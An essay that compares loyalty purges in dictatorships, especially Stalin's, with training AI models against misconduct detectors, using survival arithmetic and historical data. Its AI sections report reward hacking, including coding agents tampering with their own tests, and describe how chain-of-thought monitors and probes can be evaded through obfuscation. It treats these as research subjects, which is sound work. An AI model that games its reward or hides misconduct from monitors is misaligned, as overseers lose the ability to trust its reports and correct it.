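# Do loyalty purges and training against detectors breed better concealment?

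## Loyalty purges, AI detectors and the claim made about both

A loyalty purge is the removal of a group of officials, by dismissal, prison or death, because a ruler suspects them of disloyalty. According to a familiar argument, purges defeat their own purpose. A ruler can remove only the people he catches, and the easiest to catch are open dissenters, who show their disloyalty. Dissemblers, the disloyal officials who successfully act loyal, keep their posts. After enough purges, everyone left at court looks loyal, and any who are disloyal are good at hiding it.

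Some AI safety researchers make a similar argument about training AI models. A detector is any procedure that flags suspected misconduct, such as a loyalty check on officials or a program that monitors an AI. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a detector catches it misbehaving. Training then reduces the misconduct that the detector flags, but misconduct that it misses goes unpenalised and may survive or even grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosts, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In it, he wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

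Yudkowsky did not give the proportions, which a developer needs to know. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, leaves open whether a model trained with a lie detector would learn to tell the truth or just become a better liar. Experiments can settle that, at least for particular models and detectors. The claim about loyalty purges is harder to study because people who successfully hide their disloyalty leave historians little evidence to count.

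### What a purge is, and what a ruler has to go on

Political scientists disagree about what counts as a purge. Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, reports that some authors require jail or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. He divides a purge into two decisions. The ruler first chooses between demotion, which leaves the target in a lower office, and expulsion, which removes the target from every post that gives access to power. The ruler then chooses whether to grant an expelled official clemency, which means an obscure private life, or to impose exile, prison or execution. Demotion fits the argument about dissemblers poorly, since a demoted official is still inside the regime and can still betray it.

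In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, Goldring and Matthews studied elites in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020 and found that rulers imprisoned purged insiders more often than they executed, exiled or simply dismissed them. They argue that an execution alarms the remaining insiders, who may organise a coup before they are purged too, whereas imprisonment keeps a dangerous rival from plotting and frightens the others less.

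A purge rests on a guess about what an official privately wants or might do, whereas an ordinary dismissal responds to something others can see, such as a lost battle or a missed target. Rulers sometimes present a purge as a campaign against corruption, so the historical record does not always show which took place.

A ruler cannot observe loyalty directly, so he relies on loyalty signals, meaning anything he can observe and treats as evidence of loyalty or disloyalty. These include what an official says in meetings, who he associates with, and the denunciations made by or against him. Soviet party commissions in the 1920s had members present a short autobiography and then questioned them in front of an audience. Past conduct can also be a signal. Goldring and Matthews argue in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that dictators who seized power in a coup gain by purging the people who helped them,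 because those people have shown they are willing to overthrow a ruler.

Officials can fake some signals of loyalty much more easily than others. Praising the leader is easy, and a practised liar can do it as much as anyone, but an official who joined a coup can't undo it. A purge based on speeches therefore gives liars an advantage that a purge based on coup records does not. This alone is reason to doubt that all purges have the same effect on who is left.

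### How a reasoning model learns, and where detectors look

A reasoning model is an AI model that works through a problem in text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such systems as spending extra time and computing power on building this chain.

Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as writing a piece of code, and a program scores each one, in this case by running tests on the code. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make whatever led to high scores more likely and whatever led to low scores less likely. Developers repeat this cycle many times. The method suits reasoning because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a computer can check the outcome of many such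 tasks automatically.

The training score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way they did not intend, such as disabling the tests that code must pass. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects examples, from a boat in a racing game that circled to pick up power-ups instead of finishing the race to recent coding agents that tamper with their own tests. Asking a model to stop helps little. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by the evaluator METR in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 70% with a request not to reward hack. He also points out that training strengthens the habit, because a successful hack raises the score.

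Developers look for misconduct mainly in a model's reasoning and its actions. They use monitors, programs that read either one and flag misconduct, and these are usually other AI models. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors which read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, outperform those which see only actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that misbehaving models often announce it in their chains of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". They explain that current models have to write down intermediate steps on hard enough problems, because they can't carry out enough of them internally, and tend to write them down on easier ones too. Pure outcome-based training also scores only the final answer, so it puts little pressure on the model to make its chain of thought look innocent.

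That advantage could disappear if developers penalised the chain of thought itself. OpenAI tested this concern in a March 2025 experiment.

The other place to look is inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, to judge, for example, whether the model is lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes as a candidate tool for detecting deception and lists several studies in which they failed.

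Monitorability is the degree to which people can catch a model's misconduct by examining its reasoning, actions or other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that support monitorability in new models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and found many of them weakening.

### How detectors go wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of guilty cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. The statistician Stephen Fienberg, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the polygraph, or lie detector, gave a loyalty-screening example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002). A hypothetical agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and can set the test to be sensitive or strict.

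| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged, out of 9,990 | about 1,590 | about 40 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | about 16% | about 0.4% |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

The committee found both settings unacceptable for a government agency. A ruler who cares little about innocent officials would pick the sensitive one. Nearly everyone he purged would be loyal, but he would cut the number of spies from ten to two. Both facts complicate the popular argument that a purge mainly removes candid critics. People who make that argument also tend to overlook the possibility that few dissemblers remain.

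AI developers can measure these rates more easily than rulers can, because a ruler seldom has a set of known traitors on whom to test his loyalty checks. AISI staff built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests and revised it several times to reduce false positives. They then ran it on cheating examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

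### The premises

The claim that purging or penalising breeds better concealment depends on four premises:

1. The detector catches some kinds of disloyalty or misconduct more readily than others.
2. Ability to conceal varies, whether between officials or between the versions of a model that training could produce.
3. That ability persists from one round to the next.
4. Hidden misconduct still pays.

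Each needs its own test, and needs it twice, since a premise could hold for courtiers and fail for software.

A true positive rate of 80% is an average, so it can hide uneven detection. In one version of Fienberg's agency, each of the ten spies has an 80% chance of failing, and the two who pass are lucky. In another, eight clumsy spies always fail and two skilled ones always pass. Two spies remain either way, but only the second test leaves the agency with its best liars. Fienberg's figures also assume that no spy tries to beat the test, though real spies might. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) warns that people can learn to mimic some physiological responses of the truthful, and that those with strong incentives and resources are the main concern. AI lie detectors have blind spots as well. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce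 Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that its detector responds mostly to whether a statement is true, but partly to incidental features unrelated to truth. This analysis covers a single example, so it shows that a blind spot exists but gives little indication of its size.

A purge can favour better liars only if some people hide disloyalty better than others, and they almost certainly do. For models, there is direct evidence that the ability to conceal changes with training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. If ordinary training can make concealment easier, an experiment that finds more concealment after training against a detector needs a comparison model trained without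 the detector to show that the detector was responsible.

It is an open question whether any gain in concealment lasts among officials after a purge. Someone who hid his views through one purge may do worse in the next, when the ruler looks for something else, and the recruits who fill the empty posts have not been through a purge. A model has no such turnover within a single training run. An adjustment that made an undetected hack more likely stays in the weights until later training reverses it.

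*Avoiding AI Deception* acknowledges that its own method, adding a lie detector to training, does not remove the incentive to lie, because a lie that people like still scores well if it gets past the detector. *Deep Deceptiveness* goes further, arguing that training cannot simply delete deception, because a sufficiently general problem-solver will tend to find its way back to fooling its overseers if doing so would in fact serve its objectives. The essay's argument is about future systems, and it uses an invented story as an illustration. Hidden misconduct does not always bring an advantage, however. A model that can earn full marks honestly gains nothing by cheating, and a secretly disloyal person who has to act loyal every working day may end up doing much the same work as a loyal colleague.

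### What a quiet detector can mean

When a loyalty check flags nobody after a purge, there are three possible explanations, and the same three apply when a detector flags nothing in a model trained against it. The purge may have removed the disloyal officials, as the ruler hopes, just as training may have erased the model's tendency to cheat. The disloyalty may only have been deterred, so that disloyal officials remain but do nothing while they fear detection. A model might similarly keep its tendency to cheat but show it only where a check seems unlikely. Or the misconduct may be continuing, hidden from the detector.

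AI researchers usually call that last kind of change obfuscation, meaning that misconduct continues but the detector no longer flags it. Obfuscation need not be planned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes became unreliable after reinforcement learning that had never targeted them.

The detector gives the same reading in all three cases, but the danger differs. Deterred officials may act as soon as the ruler weakens or the checks lapse, and hidden misconduct is already doing harm. The polygraph programmes that Fienberg reviewed show how hard it is for an agency to tell the cases apart. Some federal agencies were getting very few positive results. Fienberg thought such programmes might well deter violations if employees believed the polygraph worked, but would still miss most of the serious violators. A low count could therefore mean that employees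 were honest, that the test had deterred them, or that several were undiscovered spies. His committee feared that agencies would assume their employees were honest and relax their other security checks.

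## What repeated removal does to a mixed group of officials

The claim that purges leave a ruler surrounded by hidden enemies is partly about survival rates, so an invented example can test it. A court has 1,000 officials, of whom 800 are loyal, 150 are open dissenters and 50 are dissemblers. In each round, the ruler removes 60% of the open dissenters, 10% of the dissemblers and, by mistake, 5% of the loyal. Nobody changes sides or gets better at hiding, and for now the empty posts stay empty. Each round multiplies a group's size by the share that survives, so after three rounds about 686 loyal officials remain (800 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

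| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal officials | 800 | 760 | 722 | 686 |
| Open dissenters | 150 | 60 | 24 | 10 |
| Dissemblers | 50 | 45 | 41 | 36 |
| Disloyal, as a share of all officials | 20% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Dissemblers, as a share of the disloyal | 25% | 43% | 63% | 79% |
| Dissemblers, as a share of all officials | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
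| Share of the disloyal that the next round would catch | 47.5% | 39% | 29% | 20% |

On these numbers the purge achieves much of what the ruler wants, cutting the disloyal from 200 to 46 and the dissemblers among them from 50 to about 36. But it removes open dissenters much faster, so dissemblers go from a quarter of the disloyal to almost four fifths. Their share of the whole court barely changes. It rises slightly in the first round, when the ruler removes 13.5% of all officials but only 10% of dissemblers, and falls back once most of the open dissenters are gone.

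In the bottom row of the table, the detector catches a smaller share of the disloyal each round, although the detector has not changed. *Heterogeneity's ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes how the individuals at highest risk tend to leave a cohort of people, animals or machines first, so the group's rate can follow a quite different path from any individual's. Each dissembler here runs the same 10% risk in the fourth round as in the first. A historian who found that successive purges caught a shrinking share of traitors could not conclude from this alone that officials had learned to hide.

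This unevenness leaves more disloyal officials in place after repeated purges. If a second court had 200 disloyal officials who were all equally easy to catch, at 47.5% a round, its first purge would also remove 95 of them, so the ruler couldn't tell from that figure which court he had. After three rounds, though, the second court would have 29 disloyal officials left, while the first would have 46.

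Loyal officials also make up a larger share of those removed in later rounds. In the first round, 95 of the 135 officials the ruler removes are disloyal. A fourth round would remove about 44, of whom only about nine would be disloyal.

### Most of the disloyal, or most of the court?

In the example, most of the disloyal officials who remain are dissemblers. The same would happen, given enough rounds, wherever the ruler catches open dissenters more easily than dissemblers. The claim that purges select for dissemblers could mean this, or it could mean that most of all the remaining officials are dissemblers. The second claim is far more alarming, but it is false here, since dissemblers are 36 of the 732 survivors.

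Dissemblers become more common relative to loyal officials only if the ruler removes them at a lower rate. If he removes a share *d* of the dissemblers and a share *l* of the loyal officials in a round, the number of dissemblers per loyal official is multiplied by (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *l*). With *d* at 10% and *l* at 5%, that is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, slightly below 1, so the ratio falls slowly.

If the ruler removes everyone his detector flags, *l* is the detector's false positive rate and *d* is its true positive rate for dissemblers alone. The condition then requires the detector to do worse than chance on dissemblers, which means flagging them less often than it flags loyal officials, not just rarely.

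That could happen if the ruler relies on the wrong signs of loyalty. For example, a ruler who treats bad news as a sign of disloyalty will flag a loyal official who reports a failed harvest and overlook a disloyal one who tells him the harvest was good.

Suppose he wrongly removes 20% of the loyal each round while the other rates stay the same. After three rounds, about 410 loyal officials, 10 open dissenters and 36 dissemblers remain. Dissemblers have risen from 5% to 8% of the court, though the disloyal as a whole have fallen from 20% to 10%. Dissemblers would eventually outnumber the loyal, but only after 24 rounds, when about four of each would be left from the original thousand officials.

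Historical purges give some idea of whether such rates are realistic. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) collects historians' estimates of the share of party members expelled in Soviet and Chinese purges. The Soviet figures range from 3% in 1924 to 25% in 1921–23, and the Chinese ones from 9% to 23%. The milder version of the example removes 13.5% of officials in its first round, which is close to the Soviet figure for 1928. The harsher version removes about 25% in its first round and more than 20% in each of the next two. The Soviet party did not keep up that pace. It expelled 17–22% of members in 1933–34, but 9–13% in 1935 and about 10% in 1936. None of these figures separates loyal members from disloyal ones, so they can't show whether *d* was ever smaller than *l*.

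### Recruits, and removal at random

Rulers usually fill the posts they empty. If recruits come from a population with the same mix as the original court, three rounds at the milder rates leave 919 loyal officials, 30 open dissenters and 50 dissemblers. There are as many dissemblers as at the start because new ones arrive about as fast as the ruler catches the old ones. They make up 62% of the disloyal, compared with 79% when posts stay empty, because each intake also includes open dissenters.

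If this went on indefinitely, the court would settle at about 955 loyal officials, 15 open dissenters and 30 dissemblers. In the long run, the size of each group is proportional to its share of recruits divided by its removal rate. At the harsher rates, with 20% of loyal officials removed each round, dissemblers level off at 10.5% of the court. Sixteen loyal recruits arrive for every dissembler, so for dissemblers to become a majority, the ruler would have to remove loyal officials at more than 16 times the rate of dissemblers. Recruitment therefore makes it much harder to argue that purges leave a court made up mostly of dissemblers.

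This conclusion depends on who applies. If purges deter honest candidates, or teach future recruits to keep their opinions to themselves, each intake will contain more dissemblers than the last. A very large purge may also use up the supply of good candidates, a case that Montagnes and Wolton consider in an extension of their model.

A ruler with no information about loyalty can only remove people at random. If he removed 13.5% of every group in each round and left the posts empty, he would have 518 loyal officials, 97 open dissenters and 32 dissemblers after three rounds, the same proportions he started with. A purge, however brutal, therefore concentrates dissemblers among the disloyal only to the extent that the ruler can tell open dissenters from everyone else. If he fills the posts with recruits who are more loyal than the existing court, even random removal raises the share of loyal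 officials.

A ruler who removes every official leaves no survivors to select. *Purging the Police in Nascent Democracies* (Nalepa and Piotrowska, 2024) models this choice for new democracies that inherit a dictatorship's police. A government can keep the old officers, vet them one by one, or replace them all with recruits who share its views but lack training. The model predicts wholesale replacement when the old officers are less competent or more loyal to the old regime, so the trade-off between loyalty and competence limits how often a government will want to replace everyone.

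To test the model, Nalepa and Piotrowska used the records of 49 regional commissions that vetted Poland's communist secret police. The commission in Gdańsk let more than 90% of officers keep their positions, while the one in Nowy Sącz barred almost 70%. The Nowy Sącz commission interviewed no officers and relied on personnel files and its members' own knowledge of the men, so a persuasive liar had no chance to win its members over in an interview.

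### When the threat of a purge changes behaviour

In Montagnes and Wolton's model, officials respond to the threat of removal, a response the arithmetic so far has left out. The model has one ruler, many subordinates and two periods. Each subordinate is either congruent, meaning he shares the ruler's aims, or non-congruent, which includes both opponents and opportunists who joined for the privileges. The ruler knows what proportion of subordinates are congruent, but not which ones.

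In the first period each subordinate chooses how hard to work on a project of his own, and harder work makes success more likely. The ruler sees whether the project succeeded but not how much effort went into it. He then decides what share of the failures and what share of the successes to purge, and fills the vacancies from outside. Before any of this he commits himself to a level of violence, which is the harm a purged person suffers on top of losing his privileges. It could be a fine or it could be deportation. When the ruler purges only failures, a subordinate's effort is:

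effort = value of success to him + (chance that a failure leads to a purge) × (value of keeping his post + violence)

More violence always makes people work harder, but its effect on who remains depends on how violent the purge already is. Each removal has a downside for the ruler, so at low levels of violence he purges only some of those who fail. If he makes the purge more violent, failure falls faster among congruent subordinates because they have more to lose. Those who still fail are then less loyal on average, so the ruler has more reason to purge them, and the share of congruent subordinates rises.

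Once violence passes a certain threshold, the ruler is already purging everyone who fails. More violence then mainly makes more non-congruent subordinates work hard enough to succeed, so success becomes a weaker sign of loyalty. If recruits are no more loyal on average than the original officials, the share of congruent subordinates stops improving. If recruits are somewhat more loyal, the share falls, because fewer subordinates fail and so fewer recruits replace them.

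Montagnes and Wolton's graphs use a case in which a third of the existing officials and two thirds of the recruits are congruent. Their formulas imply that in this case, increasing violence from 0.35 to 0.55 (the maximum is about 0.72) raises the share of projects that succeed from 44% to 64%, but lowers the share of officials who are congruent after the purge from 58% to 51%. A ruler who looked only at results would therefore wrongly think the harsher purge had left him with better officials.

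At still higher levels of violence, a ruler with good enough recruits starts to purge successful people too. Montagnes and Wolton think Stalin's purges of the 1930s resembled this and Mao's milder campaigns of the 1950s resembled the more predictable kind. They conclude that the Great Terror of 1936–38 may have helped make people work but was poorly suited to finding a hidden fifth column, the purpose Stalin's colleagues Molotov and Kaganovich gave when they defended it.

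Non-congruent subordinates in this model can feign loyalty by working harder than they would like in order to pass as loyal. Montagnes and Wolton quote Stalin's complaint that "saboteurs disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan", but this disguise still gives the ruler the work he wants. In the second period no further purge is coming, so the non-congruent survivors go back to doing only as much as they care to. The threat of a purge therefore deters low effort only while it lasts.

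In the model, all non-congruent subordinates are equally good at concealment, and with only one purge, a difference in talent would have no time to build up. Montagnes and Wolton also assume that non-congruent subordinates care less about success, which means they always fail more often than congruent ones. The survivors of a purge are therefore always more loyal, on average, than the original group. Violence can narrow that advantage but can't reverse it, so dissemblers can't become more common relative to loyal subordinates. This result follows from the assumption about motives, and the model doesn't cover a ruler who rewards flattery over results.

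### Why a badly informed ruler removes so many innocents

Whether dissemblers gain depends on how often the ruler removes loyal people, and he might knowingly remove many of them. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that this can be a rational response to poor information. They set out the equations in an earlier working paper, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007). They study Stalin's mass campaigns against ordinary citizens and explicitly exclude his purge of political rivals, so only the reasoning carries over to officials.

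In the working paper the population consists of enemies, who want the dictator gone, and passive citizens, who would put up with him. A revolt succeeds if enemies exceed some critical share of the population. The secret police label every person as an enemy or as passive, and they are right about each one with the same probability, which is above one half. The dictator knows how many enemies there are and how accurate his police are. He removes as many of the people labelled enemies as it takes to bring the real enemies down to the critical share, and he stops there because each removal has a cost. The number he needs to remove, as a share of the population, is:

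(share of enemies − critical share) ÷ (share of labelled people who really are enemies − critical share)

The table applies this to a country where 10% of people are enemies and the dictator is safe once that share falls to 5% or less.

| Accuracy of the police | Share of the population removed | Enemies removed | Innocents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
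| 80% | 19.4% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 25.5% |

At 80% accuracy the dictator removes almost twice as many people as there are enemies in the country, mainly because passive citizens are so numerous that even a modest error rate leads him to remove many of them. Removing innocent people also shrinks the population, so the remaining enemies make up a larger share of it, and he has to remove a few more of them to reach safety.

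Gregory and colleagues compared the model with three campaigns. During the drive against wealthier peasants in 1930, the leadership complained that local officials were sweeping up poor and middling ones. In the Great Terror, it made no effort to prevent such mistakes. Stalin told citizens to report suspected enemies even if they were right only 5% of the time. Police executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested in 1930 and 85% in 1937, which the working paper treats as a sign of poorer information, more enemies, or both.

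The model fits the evidence only loosely. If enemies are a minority and the police do better than chance, as the working paper assumes, its formula for the ratio of convictions to arrests can't give a figure above one half. It therefore can't produce 85%, though it gets the direction of the change right. Regional police chiefs also lobbied for higher quotas, and the model doesn't account for police with interests of their own. Sonin (2008), in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, accepts that three campaigns cannot prove the model and says only that it is consistent with them.

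Enemies in this model all conceal themselves equally well and do not choose how much to conceal. The accuracy figure already includes the effect of their concealment. Some survive because the police happened to mislabel them, and others because the dictator reached safety before he had removed everyone on the list. Neither takes skill, so a first purge does not make the survivors harder to catch in a second unless the police repeat their earlier mistakes. Because the police do better than chance on every enemy, the dictator always removes a larger share of enemies than of innocents, and no enemy can look more loyal than a loyal citizen.

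The biggest omission is that repression itself may change how well people hide. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression can leave an autocrat less secure because it reduces his information about discontent. Based on the table, if fear made people guarded enough to lower police accuracy from 90% to 80%, the dictator would have to remove nearly twice as many people to be equally safe, and more than twice as many innocent ones.

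## Who was removed and who survived in recorded purges

Nobody has measured how fast a real purge removes open dissenters compared with hidden ones, because no historian has a list of the officials who hid their opposition. Political scientists have compared purged and surviving officials on recorded facts such as rank, age, career and date of appointment. The clearest pattern they have found concerns power, and it only partly supports the idea that purges mainly remove open dissenters.

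### Power as the mark of a victim

In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) argued that a dictator purges his officers when they are temporarily too weak to stop him, rather than when he most fears a coup, because strong officers who see a purge coming will overthrow him first.

In Sudduth's model, a dictator's officers have a probability *p*₁ of succeeding if they launch a coup now, and *p*₂ if they wait. A purge of intensity *c* takes time to work, so it lowers only their later chance, to *p*₂ ÷ (1 + *c*). They tolerate the purge as long as that later chance is at least as good as their present one. The harshest purge the dictator can carry out without provoking a coup is therefore *c* = *p*₂ ÷ *p*₁ − 1. If the officers' chance is 20% now and would otherwise rise to 50%, he can purge up to *c* = 1.5, which lowers their later chance to 20%. If their chance is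 already as high as it will ever be, any purge would provoke a coup, so he doesn't purge them.

Sudduth reasoned that officers are weak just after a successful coup, because its success has shown how many armed men back the new leader. To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of military and security figures under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were more likely than others to purge during their first five years or so. Purges also became more likely, and reached higher ranks, when the estimated risk of a successful coup fell below its usual level for the country. A wave of removals may therefore mean that the officers could not resist, rather than that the ruler had found more traitors.

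These data don't show which of the purged officers had been candid. Sudduth counted a removal as a purge if the officer was popular enough to be a threat, had criticised the leader's policies, or was suspected of plotting. The purges therefore include both Algerian president Chadli Benjedid's dismissal of officers who openly opposed his economic reforms and Syrian president Hafez al-Assad's removal of officers for their loyalty to his ambitious brother.

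Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge*, listed 572 people who had sat on the main ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships, 160 of them in the Soviet Politburo. The dictators purged 91, or 16%. They purged 32% of those who were on the ruling body when the regime began, but only 11% of those who joined later. The original members were at higher risk in all ten of the study's statistical models, which adjusted for such things as age, time in office and military background. Estimates of their risk ranged from about two and a half times to nearly 14 times that of later members.

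Goldring and Matthews attribute the gap to a difference in power. Founders bargained for their posts when the dictator needed them, filled their ministries with their own people, and know one another from the struggle that brought them to power. Later arrivals owe their posts to the dictator, who has had time to vet them. The researchers chose the 16 regimes for variety and available sources, not at random, but the result held when they left out each regime in turn.

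Even a threefold difference in risk changed the make-up of these bodies only modestly. Founders were 25% of everyone who served and 21% of those who escaped a purge.

If rulers choose their victims by power, the effect on concealment depends on whether powerful officials are more or less candid than weak ones. If they are equally candid, a purge leaves the mix of open dissenters and dissemblers unchanged. But an official with an army behind him can speak his mind more safely, and if that makes the powerful more candid, the purge also removes candour. The ambitious may instead reach the top by hiding their ambitions, in which case a purge of the powerful would hit dissemblers hardest. Goldring and Matthews did not measure candour, so their figures are compatible with any of these possibilities. One of their examples, the former partisan commander Sreten Žujović, was the only member of Yugoslavia's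 Politburo who dared to challenge Josip Broz Tito in 1948. He tried to speak out at a Central Committee meeting, his colleagues accused him of spying for the Soviets, and Tito imprisoned him. Žujović was both powerful and candid, so either trait could explain his removal.

### The Soviet party checks of 1933 to 1936

In 1933, Joseph Stalin's party sought to purge members who hid their dissent as well as those who voiced it. *On Party Purges*, a decree issued that April by the Central Committee of the All-Union Communist Party, ordered the expulsion of "open and secret" violators of party discipline, including members who expressed doubts about party decisions or dismissed its plans as impossible. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine lists "double-dealers" as another of the six categories the decree targeted.

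Its method suited the second group better. As in the 1920s, members went through the check in front of an audience, which gave confident speakers an advantage. The decree also exempted members of the Central Committee unless a party meeting asked to examine them. This check therefore spared the most powerful people in the party, the opposite of what happened four years later.

Nikolai Ezhov, a rising party official, ran the next round, a verification of every member's party documents. The Hoover Institution's *Directing the Purges and Supervising the NKVD*, a chapter from a biography of Ezhov, gives his figures. By December 1935 the party had expelled 177,000 people, or 9.1% of its membership, and the police had arrested about 15,000 of them. In June 1936 Ezhov told the Central Committee that most of those expelled were not enemies, but had concealed their past or committed some other minor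 offence. Many had evidently been hiding something, but not necessarily disloyalty, since a clerk who kept quiet about his father's shop could still be a sincere communist.

Stalin believed that purges favoured evasive people. In March 1935 he complained to party officials that good people sometimes lost their membership while "scoundrels remain, because they dodge very adroitly". His remark is weak evidence that purges had this effect, because he gave no figures and was arguing for tighter control of the membership.

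Some of the failures were due to local party organisations rather than clever evasion. Many treated the verification as a formality, and some asked to do it without calling in every member because they found the interviews unpleasant, which Ezhov refused to allow. Other people came under suspicion because of where they were from. In 1936 a commission examined the cases of 368 Polish political émigrés, of whom 53 were arrested and 238 exiled.

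What counted as disloyalty was also changing. In June 1935 the Central Committee expelled Avel Enukidze, who ran the Kremlin's staff, from the party for hiring and protecting employees accused of plotting against Stalin. An earlier official report had conceded that he knew nothing of the alleged plot. After that, officials who were lenient towards suspects were in danger themselves, so keeping quiet about their own opinions was no longer enough to keep them safe.

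### The Great Terror

*Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-war Years*, by Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, reports that Soviet repression first struck former political dissidents in 1935–36, then widened and peaked in 1937–38. After the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov was assassinated in December 1934, Ezhov rounded up about 1,000 former members of opposition groups in the city. Leading oppositionists had publicly recanted years earlier, but Ezhov wrote that this was a trick to escape destruction. Someone who had once dissented openly could therefore do little to save himself by later concealing his views, however skillfully.

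Open dissenters were too few to account for the later losses. In *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 'On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences'* (1956), delivered to a closed session of the party congress three years after Stalin's death, the new Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled a vote held in 1927. The opposition had won about 4,000 votes against 724,000 for the leadership, or roughly half of 1%. Some opponents no doubt voted with the leadership out of caution, but the losses Khrushchev reported were on a far larger scale. The table lists them alongside losses from the 1935 check and in the army.

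| Group | Size | Losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party members and candidates in the 1935 check | about 1.9 million | 177,000 expelled | 9% |
| Delegates to the 1934 party congress | 1,966 | 1,108 arrested | 56% |
| Central Committee members and candidates elected in 1934 | 139 | 98 arrested and shot | about 70% |
| Red Army officers of general's rank in 1936 | 1,863 | almost two thirds arrested | about 65% |

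Expulsion is much milder than execution, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. But the Central Committee clearly fared worse than the congress that elected it, and both fared far worse than the country as a whole. The encyclopedia article *Great Purge* puts the official count of executions in the Terror at 681,692, well under 1% of the Soviet population. Khrushchev pointed out that 80% of the congress delegates were longtime party members. They resembled the founders whom Goldring and Matthews found to be at greatest risk.

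The army figures come from *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025), which uses biographies of the Soviet high command compiled from archives and published sources. Higher-ranking officers and members of certain ethnic minorities were more likely to be victims. Of two officers with the same rank, the younger was usually the one purged, according to a Becker Friedman Institute brief on the study. The study treats early promotion as a sign of competence. In the Harris School of Public Policy's summary of the argument, Stalin was removing able and possibly ambitious men who might one day threaten him, rather than responding to a particular conspiracy. Early promotion is a rough measure of ability, though, because it could also reflect a powerful patron, whose arrest would then endanger everyone he had promoted.

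Some victims had spoken out. Grigory Kaminsky, the health commissar, told a Central Committee meeting in 1937 that Lavrentiy Beria, then the party boss in Georgia, had worked for a hostile intelligence service. The police arrested Kaminsky almost immediately after the meeting, and he was later shot. Robert Eikhe, a party member since 1905, seems to have been neither disloyal nor a critic. He signed a false confession under torture, then withdrew it in court and declared that he would die believing in the party's policy. He was shot two days later. Someone feigning loyalty might have said the same in the hope of a reprieve, but Khrushchev reported nothing to suggest that Eikhe was pretending.

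### What Stalin's survivors did next

Khrushchev and Beria were both members of the 1934 Central Committee, and both turned against parts of Stalin's legacy after he died. Beria had run the secret police from late 1938. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, he backed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. He also dropped the case against a group of doctors whom Stalin had accused of plotting murder. Three years later, Khrushchev denounced the Terror. Both men may have hidden their disagreement during the purges, but what they did after Stalin's death doesn't prove it.

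Khrushchev's speech gives only weak support for this. He did not claim to have disagreed at the time. He said that the truth about one later set of executions had come out only recently, because most of the Politburo had not known all the circumstances and so could not intervene. This was a convenient excuse for a man who had run the Moscow party organisation during the Terror and publicly applauded its show trials. Admitting that he had privately objected would have invited the question of why he did nothing, so his failure to claim it does not prove that his applause was sincere.

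Khrushchev also had newer reasons to turn on Stalin. A party commission had just investigated the mass repression of the 1934 Central Committee, and its findings may have changed his mind about how much of the case against the members was fabricated. He believed that Stalin, shortly before his death, had been planning to get rid of the older Politburo members. And in 1956 an attack on Stalin was useful against colleagues such as Vyacheslav Molotov, who had been closer to Stalin than Khrushchev had. Even then, Khrushchev credited Stalin with great services to the party and treated the defeat of the 1920s opposition as an achievement. He seems more likely to have come to reject part of a system he still believed in than to have secretly opposed it all his life.

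Beria's motives are even harder to determine. He may have long thought the camps wasteful, or he may have wanted popularity in a succession struggle. His colleagues arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December. In the 1956 speech, Khrushchev called him an agent of foreign intelligence, citing Kaminsky's 1937 accusation as evidence. The winners of a power struggle have reason to say that the loser had been a traitor all along, so a historian who relied on their verdicts would greatly overcount dissemblers. A private diary from the 1930s could show what either man thought at the time, but no reliable one has surfaced.

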